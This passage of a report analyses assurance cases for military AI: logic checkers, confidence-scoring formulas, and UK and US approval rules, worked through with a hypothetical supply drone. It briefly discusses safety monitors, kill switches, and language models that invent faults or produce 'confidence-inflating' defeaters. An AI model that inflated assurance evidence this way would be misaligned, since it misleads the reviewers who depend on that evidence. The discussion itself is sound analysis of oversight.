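*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) does the translation by breaking each claim into an object, a property and an environment. In "The detector finds people 15 metres away on mown routes", the object is the detector, the property is finding people at 15 metres, and the environment is mown routes. The translation turns evidence into facts and argument steps into rules.

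Suppose an engineer argues that the supply vehicle stops short of people because it detects them at 15 metres and stops within 10, and forgets the side claim. In simplified form, the rule is:

```
stops_short :- detects_at_15m, stops_within_10m.
```

The symbol `:-` means "is true if". With a test report behind each condition, s(CASP) derives the conclusion without complaint. The logic alone cannot expose the gap, because Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Enabling Theory-based Continuous Assurance*, allow a step to have "zero or more" side claims. The structural check in ASCE catches the mistake instead, since missing side claims are among the errors it reports. The engineer then adds one:

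```
stops_short :- detects_at_15m, stops_within_10m,
               nobody_appears_closer.
```

Nothing in the case supports the new condition, so s(CASP) can no longer derive the conclusion. The engineer can query whether the claim does not hold and use the explanation to trace the problem to the unsupported condition. The team now has to answer the familiar doubt about people stepping out from behind parked lorries.

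But the engineer could also have written "these two conditions are sufficient" as the side claim and attached the minutes of a meeting. Both programs would have accepted this, because they can check that the space has been filled but not that its content is true.

### What people must tell the checker first

Murugesan and colleagues tried the method on an assurance case for surveillance flights inside a fixed boundary, using ArduCopter, open-source software for flying drones. Several of their checks test for faults in meaning as well as structure, and each of these depends on a list that people write beforehand.

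| Check | Example | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Software cannot both have no vulnerabilities and have residual security risks | Pairs of properties that contradict each other |
| Adequacy | A claim to have met the civil standard for software testing needs three particular test results | The results that each claim requires |
| Completeness | Every assessment of the drone must be finished; the checker found that the security assessment was not | The full set of assessments |
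| Compatibility | A testing argument for less critical software should not sit beside a code-coverage argument for the most critical kind | The combinations to forbid |

The lists take expertise to write, but a team can reuse them every time the case changes, and a computer will check every claim, including those a tired reviewer might skip. Murugesan and colleagues report positive feedback from people who write and evaluate assurance cases, but don't say how many faults the checker found and missed, which would be more useful.

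Software like this would probably have flagged the Nimrod hazards that BAE Systems left open, since a claim without support stays unproved. But it would have accepted the false statement that a fire suppression system protected the dry bay. In the translation, a measured claim counts as true if its evidence is present and no defeater applies, and the program has no way to check the evidence against the aircraft itself.

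### Rebuilding the case after a change

CLARISSA can also assemble parts of a case from "theories". These are argument templates that list the conditions for their use, the evidence they need and the doubts that usually arise. Experts could approve a theory once, and later reviewers would only have to check that a project had applied it properly. The ArduCopter case uses four theories.

Varadarajan and colleagues also simulate an update in which a programmer makes the code depend on log4j, a software library with a known security flaw. A program that tracks changes detects the new code and reruns the analyses that depend on it. One analysis no longer supports a security claim, so the software generates a defeater and attaches it to that claim in the main case.

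This addresses Adelard's concern, raised in its templates for Dstl, that updates may come faster than people can review them. The reviewer sees which claim has lost its support without rereading everything. The scenario is easy, though, because the flaw was already known and an existing tool could detect it. If retraining makes a detector worse at finding people in fog, the same process will not raise a defeater unless somebody has included a test for fog.

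### Scoring confidence

The logical checks do not measure how strongly a duty holder should believe the conclusion, so many researchers have proposed ways to calculate that confidence as a number. Engineers judge how likely each lowest-level claim is to be true, and a formula combines these judgements step by step up to the top-level claim.

Bloomfield and Rushby give one historical argument for using numerical estimates and one against. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, American decision-makers interpreted "fair chance" differently, and a number might have prevented the confusion. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious doubts about the seals in cold weather.

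CLARISSA originally favoured adding up the doubts about sub-claims. If each of 20 sub-claims has a confidence of 99%, the doubts add up to 20%, which leaves 80% confidence in the claim above. In December 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending this rule for general use, as well as one that multiplies the confidences. Both rules gave the top claim of any large case a very low score and barely reflected the structure of the argument. Their new method has a different formula for each way sub-claims can support a claim. The table applies the old and new rules to three sub-claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

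| How the sub-claims relate | Calculation | Confidence in the claim above |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Add the doubts | 55% |
| All needed, and independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| Each depends on the one before | Multiply, with the second and third re-estimated as 89% and 95% if the earlier ones hold | 76% |
| Each covers a separate share of the concerns (50%, 30% and 20%) | Take the weighted average | 86.5% |
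| Each covers the same concerns by independent means | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

The same starting figures can therefore give anything from 55% to 99.7%, depending largely on which relationship the engineer chooses. An engineer who wants a good score may be tempted to choose the relationship that produces one. Gohar and colleagues warn that people can manipulate confidence measures to create an illusion of rigour.

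The method combines the sub-claims, then multiplies the result by confidence in the side claim, which can oddly leave the final score lower than confidence in either sub-claim alone. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, engineers are 95% sure from testing that a program contains no unreachable code, and 90% sure from a separate analysis of the code. Multiplying the doubts of 5% and 10% gives a combined confidence of 99.5%. The engineers are also 90% sure of the side claim that the two methods are independent enough, which reduces the score to about 89.5%.

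Bloomfield and Rushby take this to mean that a second kind of evidence adds little when the side claim is weak. But 89.5% is less than the 95% from testing alone. Even if the two methods are not independent, the test results still stand, so the engineers should be at least 95% sure. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend their scores partly for weighing the cost of evidence against the confidence it brings, but by that measure the extra analysis would seem to have made things worse.

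### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined twelve earlier scoring methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They altered the inventors' own examples and showed that every method could give implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby say that their new method is not susceptible to these counterexamples. Their claim holds better for some of the counterexamples than for others.

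The new method works well on a case that depends on a complete list of hazards. Under one older method, cutting confidence in the list from 85% to 0.01% reduced confidence in the system's safety only from 89.5% to 86.4%. Under the new method, the same cut reduces it from 76.5% to practically zero. Multiplying by confidence in the side claim, that the list is complete, is right here because engineers who have probably missed a hazard can't conclude that the system is safe.

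Another counterexample shows that the average confidence depends on how finely engineers divide an argument. If two sub-claims have confidences of 95% and 50%, their average is 72.5%. If the engineers split the first into ten smaller claims of 95% each, the average rises to 90.9%, although nobody has learned anything new. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived and reply that each smaller claim would deserve less confidence. A better answer is to use their own weights, because the average stays at 72.5% if the ten claims share the weight of the original one.

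Graydon and Holloway also considered how an average can hide one very weak sub-claim among many strong ones. Bloomfield and Rushby respond that reviewers would already have rejected the weak claim as untrue, because scoring begins only after the argument has passed the logical check. This works for a claim that nobody believes, but a claim at 70% might get through, and with 19 others at 99% the average would still be 97.6%. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the individual scores would show the weak claim, so a duty holder should look at those before the average.

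Bloomfield and Rushby do not always apply the logical check before scoring confidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) scores the claim that a dangerous AI function would be taken out of service within a week. Confidence is 48% that monitoring would detect a new attack in time, 81% that staff would then revise the safety case and 56% that they would take the system offline. Adding the doubts about the three steps gives an overall confidence of zero, and multiplying the confidences gives about 22%. Bloomfield and Rushby rework the example and conclude that 22% is exactly right, since each step depends on the one before. But reviewers applying the logical check would be unlikely to accept a claim as true at 48% confidence, so the case should never have reached the scoring stage.

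A deeper problem is that averaging over hazards can overstate the chance that all of them have been dealt with. Suppose engineers assign 60% of the risk to one hazard, 30% to a second and 10% to everything else, and are 90%, 95% and 80% confident that they have dealt with each. The weighted average is 90.5%. But the claim these judgements support is normally that the engineers have dealt with all the hazards, and the chance of that cannot exceed 80%, the lowest of the three figures. If the three judgements are independent, it is about 68%. The 90.5% is closer to the chance that the system copes with a typical hazard, but a duty holder could easily read it as the chance that the system copes with all of them.

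Bloomfield and Rushby sensibly treat the scores only as a supplement to the logical checks and the search for defeaters. They acknowledge that surveyed practitioners have shown little enthusiasm for such numbers. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* cites a set of 19 interviews in which at most two people named Assurance 2.0 as a way of gaining confidence.

### Language models as translators and critics

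Labelling every claim with its object, property and environment is tedious, so the CLARISSA team added language models to do it. In slides from May 2024, Bloomfield reported an accuracy of about 96% on anonymised claims from actual cases. At that rate, about eight claims in a 200-claim case would be labelled wrongly, and the checker would test a different argument from the one in the case. The errors tended to occur where a claim was too general and needed more context.

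Other researchers have used language models to look for defeaters. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) tested one model on this task. *CoDefeater* (2024) covers two case studies and includes an example about the battery of a small drone. It aimed to test whether the approach was feasible, not to measure how accurate the models' objections were. Both studies used models that developers have since replaced. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) found that newer models reviewing assurance cases still invented some faults.

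Reviewers can tolerate invented faults from a model that critiques assurance cases. A reviewer who gets ten objections and rejects seven loses about an hour and may gain three good ones. A model that drafts the argument needs to be much more reliable, because its mistakes go into the case and someone has to notice them.

Machine-generated defeaters (objections to an assurance case) can still do harm if people judge the case by how many it has. Gohar and colleagues describe "confidence-inflating" defeaters, which make a case look well tested without really challenging it, and a language model can produce hundreds of them in minutes. Varadarajan and colleagues value the quality of defeaters over their number.

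### Acceptance by certifiers

The Pentagon's test office listed ARCOS among research projects in DOT&E's *ARCOS* (2022), which does not imply approval. In June 2024, acceptance by military certifiers was still a goal. Jen Judson reported for the defence news site C4ISRNET that Benjamin Bishop, a DARPA official responsible for getting research into use, considered the technology viable but was more interested in whether the whole department could adopt it. He asked whether certifying organisations would accept the tools and whether people without PhDs could use them. He also thought the Pentagon would have to give companies an incentive, although some large technology firms had already adopted some of the tools because they saw value in them.

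The CLARISSA team has also taken its approach to a civil regulator, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in a project on licensing digital safety systems for reactors. The case study is HARDENS, a demonstration reactor protection system whose developers relied heavily on mathematical proof. Bloomfield's team could explain the core of the argument with ten generic theories. Some of the evidence existed only as instructions for generating it, and the team assumed that anyone following them would succeed. The study was meant to show the regulator what such an assurance case looks like. According to Bloomfield's slides, it did not assess whether the system would be acceptable in a reactor.

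## 2022 to 2026: what British rules ask of suppliers

DARPA's Benjamin Bishop asked whether certifying organisations would accept new kinds of evidence. In Britain, that depends largely on rules and guidance that the Ministry of Defence (MOD) and its regulators issued between 2022 and 2026. Suppose a company offers the ministry a new drone that carries supplies between bases and uses a neural network to detect masts, trees and overhead wires, which it then avoids by itself. On the older model, a remote pilot watches the camera picture and steers around these obstacles.

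### The 2022 principles

The Ministry of Defence began with a policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (June 2022). Its five principles require officials to consider how AI affects people, keep humans responsible for it, make sure the right people understand it, reduce bias and harm, and show that it is reliable, robust and secure. The ministry spent more than 18 months consulting over 100 experts on the principles.

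Most of the paper states intentions, but it gives the duty holder, who accepts the risk to life, a reason to refuse a system. It bars anyone from deploying AI without clear lines of responsibility, and says duty holders should not accept that responsibility unless they are satisfied they can exercise enough control for the risks. The duty holder for the supply drone, for example, could object that the crew would see a wire too late to intervene.

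The paper does not define how reliable a system must be or list the evidence a safety case needs. It leaves safety to the existing rules and to the Defence Safety Authority, which had yet to examine how to assure AI. An ethics panel of outside experts and officials scrutinises the ministry's approach, but it is only advisory and had played no part in the policy on AI safety by the time the paper was published.

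### What JSP 936 makes compulsory

The Ministry of Defence then published detailed instructions in November 2024, in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936. It covers AI in equipment and digital systems, including software that recognises objects, but not common office tools where the risk is low. It uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for good practice. The table gives the main technical requirements.

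| Subject | Compulsory | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Analyse the hazards that AI introduces, and pass new ones to the engineers responsible for the whole system | Include faults in the data used for machine learning, and consider how people and enemies near the system are likely to behave |
| Performance | Set targets for the operating conditions and demonstrate them with a confidence that matches the risk | State how tests will demonstrate each requirement |
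| Data | Keep separate sets for training, testing and verification, and record where the data came from | Show that the data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate |
| Testing | Cover the operational design domain, its boundaries and realistic edge cases, and show safe behaviour outside it | Give evidence that the testing is sufficient |
| Updates | Test both old and new behaviour | Make sure that people understand and manage any change in risk |
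| Service | Monitor the surroundings and the AI's performance at an appropriate rate | Have an expert check outputs that support risky decisions |

The drone's supplier would therefore have to test the detector on wires against a bright sky, and show what the drone does when it flies into fog that the design doesn't allow for. After an update that makes the detector better at spotting trees, the supplier would have to test it on wires again.

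According to the testing row, a team must run the tests, but evidence that they are sufficient is only good practice. This is odd because, in a safety case, that evidence supports the side claim, which is usually the weakest part of the argument. Where it applies, Defence Standard 00-056 partly makes up for the missing requirement by requiring a compelling case.

JSP 936 also covers requirements that engineers cannot trace into a neural network. When a component learns its behaviour, the team must show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the higher-level requirement. The Dstl templates take a similar approach, treating training images as the detailed specification.

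The safety case for the wider system must cover any safety risks specific to AI, so the drone's case would include the detector, which would not need its own. Security threats that could make the drone unsafe, such as someone tampering with the training images, also belong in the drone's case.

A team that can't meet a compulsory requirement may "tailor" the policy if it assesses and manages the added risk. The cover note calls the publication "the aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were still in development. But the team must not use AI at all if the differences between AI and ordinary software make assurance too risky.

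These instructions bind the ministry's staff, who must pass them on to companies through contracts. Staff must require suppliers to demonstrate their competence and to argue convincingly that third-party software has not undermined confidence in the product. The origin of all training and test data must also be documented. Contracts "should consider" whether the ministry gets access to those data and the algorithms after delivery. Without the drone's training images, officials could not check how many show wires, and another company would struggle to retrain the detector if the supplier went out of business.

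### Who approves and who checks

Every use of AI within the scope of JSP 936 needs an overall rating for ethical risk, which the Ministry of Defence defines broadly enough to include physical harm. The rating determines who must approve the project:

- **Minor or moderate:** the Army, Navy or other defence organisation responsible, which may delegate the decision.
- **Major:** a department-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments.
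- **Severe or critical:** the Second Permanent Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or exceptionally a minister.

American programmes also match the seniority of the approver to the risk, though they score each hazard separately. The British approval does not replace the duty holder's acceptance of the risk to life, so the drone would need both.

Teams rate the risk that remains when their controls are "in place and working as intended". That is reasonable if the controls have already been shown to work, but if the drone's safety monitor has the same blind spot as its detector, a team that trusts the monitor will underestimate the risk and may also send the decision to someone too junior.

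Each large defence organisation must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and its executive board must send the Second Permanent Secretary an annual statement of ethical assurance backed by auditable evidence. By September 2024 the ministry had appointed 18 of these officers but was still writing guidance on what evidence project teams should provide (Ministry of Defence, *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024*, 2024).

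The officers' first joint report, the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (October 2025), describes their role as "strategic and facilitative". The officers make sure their organisation has suitable processes, training and routes for raising concerns, but they do not test or certify AI systems. An officer could correctly report that the drone project had followed its process without knowing whether the detector can pick up a wire. Haddon-Cave had made the same complaint about audits of military safety cases.

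### The aviation regulator's notice

The Military Aviation Authority, which Britain set up after the Nimrod crash, carries out most of the technical scrutiny of drones. Its position on AI is in a five-page guidance notice of 10 October 2025, *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment*. The notice took effect immediately and covers AI in safety-related systems that affect an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features.

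The authority treats AI much like any other way of building a system, in that the supplier must produce enough evidence of the right kind. It accepts that the missing low-level requirements create risks that are hard to quantify, and says it cannot yet prescribe a solution "without architectural mitigation", which in practice means designing the aircraft so that less depends on the AI. The safety case should include the AI's risks and the uncertainty in the estimates of those risks.

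The authority offers four outside sources for suppliers to consider:

- **The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's AI roadmap**, with its guidance on machine learning at Levels 1 and 2. These levels cover AI that assists people or works in a team with them, so a drone that avoids obstacles with nobody supervising it may fall outside the guidance.
- **AMLAS**, York's method for producing evidence about a machine-learning component.
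- **The Safety-Critical Systems Club's objectives** for autonomous systems.
- **A joint process standard** for developing and certifying aviation products that contain AI, from SAE and the European Organisation for Civil Aviation Equipment (EUROCAE).

The joint standard would probably be the most useful of these to a certifier, because it is meant to cover approval as well as development. But in October 2025 the SAE and EUROCAE working groups were still developing it, so a supplier could not yet cite compliance with it as evidence. The Dstl templates are not on the list, although the same ministry paid for them. A contractor can still use them, but would have to explain them to the authority.

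For early uses of machine learning, the Military Aviation Authority recommends training methods such as supervised learning from large, high-quality data sets. Developers should then freeze the model, so that the version that flies is the one engineers tested, and use it only within a defined operational design domain. A system that keeps adjusting itself in flight would bring "significant certification challenges", which for now rules out much of what DARPA envisaged when it proposed assurance for systems that learn during operation.

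The authority also suggests that engineers build safety monitors by traditional methods and use them to limit what the whole aircraft can do. Bloomfield and colleagues had reached the same conclusion in the templates, where they kept machine learning out of the guards.

### The drone's route to approval

How the regulator handles the drone depends on whether it needs certification. For a certified aircraft, the supplier should raise a Military Certification Review Item, a formal record in which it proposes how to assure the AI and seeks the authority's agreement. Air traffic equipment has its own version of this record. The supplier and the authority therefore discuss the method early, when the design is still fairly easy to change.

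The level of scrutiny an uncertified drone gets depends on the danger it poses to people, its technical features and its intended use. The authority accepts the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, a civil method for assessing that danger, and advises suppliers to get in touch early. A small drone crossing an empty training area would need less assurance than a heavy one landing beside a canteen.

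Suppose the supply drone takes the uncertified route. Its engineers might go through the following steps, in which all the figures are invented:

1. They analyse the hazards and find that overhead wires are the worst, because they are thin and often invisible against trees.
2. They restrict the drone to daylight and clear air, and write requirements for each kind of obstacle.
3. They collect three separate sets of images, train the detector on one, check it on another and give the third to an independent team. They then freeze the model.
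4. They add a monitor, a short conventional program that brakes when a laser detects anything solid ahead.
5. They check that the monitor has time to work. At 15 metres a second, with a half-second delay and braking of 5 metres per second squared, the drone needs 30 metres to stop.
6. In trials, the laser picks up wires only at 20 metres. The engineers therefore limit the speed to just under 12 metres a second, at which the drone can stop in that distance.
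7. They put the limit, the trial results and the remaining doubts into the safety case, and the duty holder decides whether to accept the risk.

The speed limit improves safety here more than a better network would, and it is much easier to prove. It also slows deliveries, so the unit that ordered the drone may object.

Engineers also need a performance target for the detector. When AI replaces an existing method, the authority expects them to consider whether the old target is still acceptable. If it is, they may be able to aim for "Globally At Least Equivalent" (GALE) performance, an idea also found in the ministry's general policy. The natural comparison for the drone is the remote pilot.

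"Globally" presumably means overall, and an overall comparison can hide a dangerous weakness:

| Obstacle | Share of encounters | Missed by the pilot | Missed by the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masts and trees | 95% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Wires | 5% | 10% | 16% |
| All obstacles | 100% | 0.98% | 0.90% |

On these figures, the detector passes even though it misses wires, the obstacle the engineers feared most, more often than the pilot does. A duty holder should therefore ask for the result for each kind of obstacle. The two overall rates are also so close that the supplier would need about 40,000 independent encounters for even a 50% chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that the detector is no worse overall. That number assumes the pilot's exact error rate is already known, which is unlikely.

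### When no standard fits

The notice does not exempt suppliers who can't demonstrate compliance, either because no suitable standard exists or because the AI is too unpredictable. They must still show in the Air System Safety Case how the aircraft satisfies the fundamental principles behind the regulations. The evidence comes from trials, tests and analysis before the aircraft enters service, and from continued monitoring for counter-evidence afterwards.

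The Military Aviation Authority warns that nobody can test an AI component in every foreseeable condition, and that testing is "no substitute for appropriate development assurance". The supplier must therefore show that it built the detector carefully, acknowledge that it may still behave unexpectedly, and limit the consequences if it does. For uncertified drones with adaptive software, the authority's examples of protection include "safety net" designs, manual overrides and kill switches. A switch that cuts the motors would suit an empty range but not a crowded base, where the drone could fall on people.

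The notice doesn't specify how much of this evidence is enough. This allows unusual designs to be judged fairly and avoids a standard that would soon be out of date, but it also makes the outcome depend on the skill of the few people who negotiate each case. Leveson's practical objection to safety cases, that regulators need the expertise to judge every argument afresh, is fairly strong here.

### The 2026 handbook and safety case rules

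The Defence AI Centre, which supports the use of AI across the armed forces, published its *AI Practitioner's Handbook* in 2026 to help people carry out JSP 936. Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, an article for the law firm Burges Salmon, describes the handbook as a guide organised around the life cycle of an AI system. The handbook includes templates, checklists and a map of recommended activities, evidence and routes for escalation. Suppliers don't have to appoint their own Responsible AI Senior Officer, though many have people in similar roles.

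Two of the templates could go directly into a safety case. A model card is a short record of a model's purpose, performance, risks and limitations. A system card records the same things for the whole system and its surroundings. The drone's model card would record that the detector misses 16% of wires, and its system card would record the speed limit that compensates for this. The safety case would still need an argument connecting the two, explaining why the limit is low enough and what happens if rain shortens the laser's range.

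The handbook's legal and ethical section was unfinished when Whittaker wrote. Part 2 of JSP 936 contains the toolkit for assessing ethical risk, but it was not available to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, an undated page on a website made with Dstl. Outsiders have to ask their contact at the ministry or Dstl for it. A company new to defence can therefore read that its product needs a risk rating, but may not be able to estimate the rating before it bids.

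The Ministry of Defence revised its general rules on equipment safety in September 2026. Under the revised rules, *JSP 815 Element 7* (2026), the official who is accountable for a programme decides what form of safety case the equipment needs and whether a case for the wider system would cover it. An independent party assures the case, and the user should review it at least every two years.

A supplier that retrained the drone's detector every three months would produce eight versions in two years. The case should also change whenever there is a "material change" to the equipment's design, operation or risk. Retraining ought to count as one, but the rule does not mention it specifically, so whether the case is updated after retraining depends on the team's judgement.

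*Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, by the American think tank CSIS, describes a three-month buying route for software, AI and off-the-shelf products that opened in April 2026, compared with a previous average of 6.5 years. JSP 936 contains no exemption for quick purchases, but three months is little time to collect images, test a detector and argue that the tests are sufficient. Unless a supplier already has most of the evidence, the ministry will have to buy first and finish the safety case later.

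A shared test platform may help with the early part of this work. The Defence AI Centre's *Launching the AI Model Arena* announced a pilot in which suppliers test and demonstrate their models against defence uses. *AI in defence*, an article by the law firm Hogan Lovells, dates the pilot's opening to March 2026. Running two obstacle detectors on the same images would show which is more accurate, but whether either is safe on a particular drone also depends on the laser, the brakes and the route.

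### Whether suppliers comply

The senior officers' 2025 report is the best public evidence on compliance, but it is thin. The Ministry of Defence summarises the officers' statements but does not publish the evidence behind them, name any contracts, or state how many systems met JSP 936, needed tailoring or failed. The report describes some suppliers as exceptionally conscientious, but also notes that suppliers vary in capability and increasingly need to demonstrate compliance with legal and ethical frameworks.

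In their statements, the officers acknowledged the ministry's own shortcomings, and all named the supply of qualified and experienced staff as the most significant challenge. Some organisations lacked the maturity to be an "intelligent customer", and there was a "pressing need" for more consistent contract terms. Inconsistent terms are a serious gap because the system reaches suppliers through contracts. If one organisation's contract requires the drone's training data and another's does not, the same company can comply with both and leave the second duty holder with much weaker evidence.

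Buying in the missing expertise is only a partial answer. In *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026) used interviews and focus groups and found that several factors limit both the supply of independent AI assurance services and the demand for them.

In *Britain's military AI revolution*, an article for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) argues that secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards raise concerns about human control as Britain speeds up its use of military AI. The ministry says that its governance matches the level of AI activity, that people remain responsible throughout, and that novel or high-risk uses may need approval from very senior officials or ministers.

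The two accounts of contractors differ less than they seem to, because the ministry's own officers reported that it lacks the staff to question suppliers properly. The complaint about safeguards is only partly fair, since JSP 936 requires a good deal of testing, including tests outside the intended conditions. But the ministry wrote those requirements, can tailor them and checks its own compliance, and the public sees a summary. Its policy calls for as much transparency as security allows, and the ministry decides how much that is. Publishing how many projects needed the requirements tailored, and which ones they missed, would probably reveal little to an enemy and would let outsiders judge whether the tests are compulsory in practice.

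Another criticism is that the ministry does not keep central records of AI use in its policy documents. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reported in November that the ministry had confirmed this in response to a freedom of information request, and that it leaves individual staff to verify what AI produces. This does not necessarily breach JSP 936, which requires people to label documents made with AI where the policy applies but does not require a central list. It also doesn't directly affect whether a drone can detect a wire, but it would matter more if staff used AI to draft or review the drone's safety case, because a hurried reader may not check the result.

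## 2023 to 2026: how the United States tests and approves military AI

In the United States, more people share the decision to approve a military AI system than in Britain, where a duty holder reads one safety case and accepts or refuses the remaining risk. US policy officials approve the idea of an autonomous weapon, testers report on how well it works, and safety and airworthiness authorities release it for use. In 2026 the Pentagon set out to speed up the whole process, and Congress considered writing parts of it into law.

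### Which weapons need senior approval

The main rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a directive that the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

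Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It needs a second approval before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. The table applies the several exemptions to the hypothetical supply vehicle, which in this example belongs to the US Army.

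| Version of the vehicle | What the directive requires |
|---|---|
| Unarmed, drives itself | Nothing, because unarmed platforms are outside its scope |
| Has a gun, and a soldier selects every target | Testing, but no senior approval |
| Has a gun that shoots down incoming drones to protect the vehicle, with an operator supervising | Testing, but no senior approval |
| Has a gun that finds and fires at enemy soldiers by itself | Senior approval before development and again before fielding |
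| Has the same gun, changed so much that the first approval no longer covers it | Both approvals again |

The unarmed version could still run somebody over. The ordinary safety process covers that danger, because the directive is about the use of force.

Its central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) points out that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. The requirement does not demand manual control of the weapon. A Congressional Research Service analyst cited in *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that a person could assess the surroundings, decide to deploy the weapon and then let it operate alone.

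The last row of the table is difficult to apply to machine learning. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. If a contractor retrains the gun's target detector every month, it could argue that the algorithm is the same and only the data are new. An official could reply that a network with millions of new parameter values is a new algorithm. The directive requires the services and the testing offices to watch for changes that call for more tests, but it leaves to judgement when retraining becomes a substantial difference, much as the British rule on "material change" does.

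The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review for urgent military need. Since December 2025 the Pentagon has had to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days, in an unclassified document that describes the weapon, the reason for the waiver and how long it is expected to last. Basumallik and colleagues found a gap in this rule, which doesn't require anyone to tell Congress if a waiver lasts longer than expected.

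### Testing, release and the missing argument

Senior approval does not replace testing. Developmental testers, who work with the engineers, check whether a design meets its specification. Operational testers then have ordinary troops use the equipment in realistic conditions against people playing the enemy. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees operational testing for major programmes and reports the results.

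Under the directive, the tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works against an enemy who is trying to defeat it, and that it attacks only within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't stay within those limits, it must break off the attack or ask an operator. The Department of Defense doesn't define "sufficient" numerically, but it makes the research and engineering office responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

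The same office oversees "concrete, testable requirements" for every part of the weapon that is not AI. For the AI, it works with the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer on testable requirements for carrying out the department's ethical principles. One of those principles is reliability within well-defined uses, which also applies to the gun's detector. However, the engineers who specify the detector start from a statement of ethics rather than the kind of engineering requirements used for the gun's brakes and bearings.

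The directive refers to MIL-STD-882 for system safety, so engineers score each hazard individually before officials accept its risk. The Army's testers issue a safety release before soldiers take part in a trial, and each service has an airworthiness authority that must clear an aircraft before it flies.

Neither the directive's policy nor its list of duties mentions a safety case or an assurance case. The operational test office's manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems (December 2024) and the research and engineering office's guidebook for developmental testers (February 2025) give more detailed advice. A programme can choose to write an assurance case, perhaps with DARPA's assurance tools. But a weapon's file could contain good test results for the detector and a low score for the hazard of shooting the wrong person, with no written explanation of why the results justify the score.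 In a British safety case, that explanation would be a side claim, which a reviewer could challenge. Senior American reviewers may well ask for it, but the directive does not require anyone to write it down beforehand.

### Learned pilots in the X-62A

The best-known American flights of machine-learning software took place in the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter that the Air Force Test Pilot School flies at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The X-62A can imitate the handling of other aircraft, which made it convenient for testing new control software. Under a DARPA programme called Air Combat Evolution, companies trained software agents in simulation to fight at close range, then loaded them into the X-62A. The agents first flew it in December 2022, and in September 2023 they flew it against an F-16 with a human pilot.

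When DARPA and the Air Force announced the dogfights in April 2024, they described three safeguards. Safety pilots sat in the aircraft and could switch the agent off, though they never had to during the dogfights. The team began with defensive manoeuvres before moving on to attacks. The agents also had to follow the training rules that keep human pilots apart in practice fights.

The switch alone would have been weak protection. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered that distance in just over a second, hardly enough time for a pilot to notice a mistake, take over and turn away. Most of the protection must have come from keeping the aircraft out of that position.

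The Air Force approved only a series of test flights with a qualified person on board. The X-62A carried no weapons, so the senior review in Directive 3000.09 would not have applied to the flights. An armed aircraft that used the same agents to choose and attack targets would need both flight approval and the senior review.

The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. GE estimates that recertifying even modest changes to such software can take a year. The team could work faster because approval depended on the safety pilot and the limits around the agent, which stayed in place while the agent changed.

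The software changes also mean that the flights provide little evidence about any single version. Even if one unchanged agent had flown all 21 without needing the switch, this would show, at 95% confidence, only that it needs the switch on fewer than about 13 flights in 100. The actual evidence is weaker because the software changed so much. The X-62A flights demonstrate well how to test a learned component safely, but they give a certifier much less evidence about when the aircraft can fly without a safety pilot.

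### A smaller test office and a faster timetable

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the operational test office to 46 government staff, about half its previous size, and ended its contractor support. In 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress to cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. Congress has barred the Pentagon from eliminating certain teams that attack systems during operational tests to find security flaws, unless the secretary first gives Congress a certification, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

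Hegseth's AI strategy followed on 9 January 2026. Under it, the Pentagon, which also calls itself the Department of War, aims to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release and makes this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers (Department of War, 2026). The target applies to general-purpose models of the kind behind chatbots, so it does not require a contractor to replace a vehicle's obstacle detector every month.

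Thirty days is still a short time for testing. Supporting an error rate below 1 in 10,000 would require about 30,000 trials without a failure, or 1,000 a day for the month. A computer can run that many questions in an afternoon, but finding questions that resemble real military use and establishing the right answers takes longer, and testers would have to do much of that work before the model was released.

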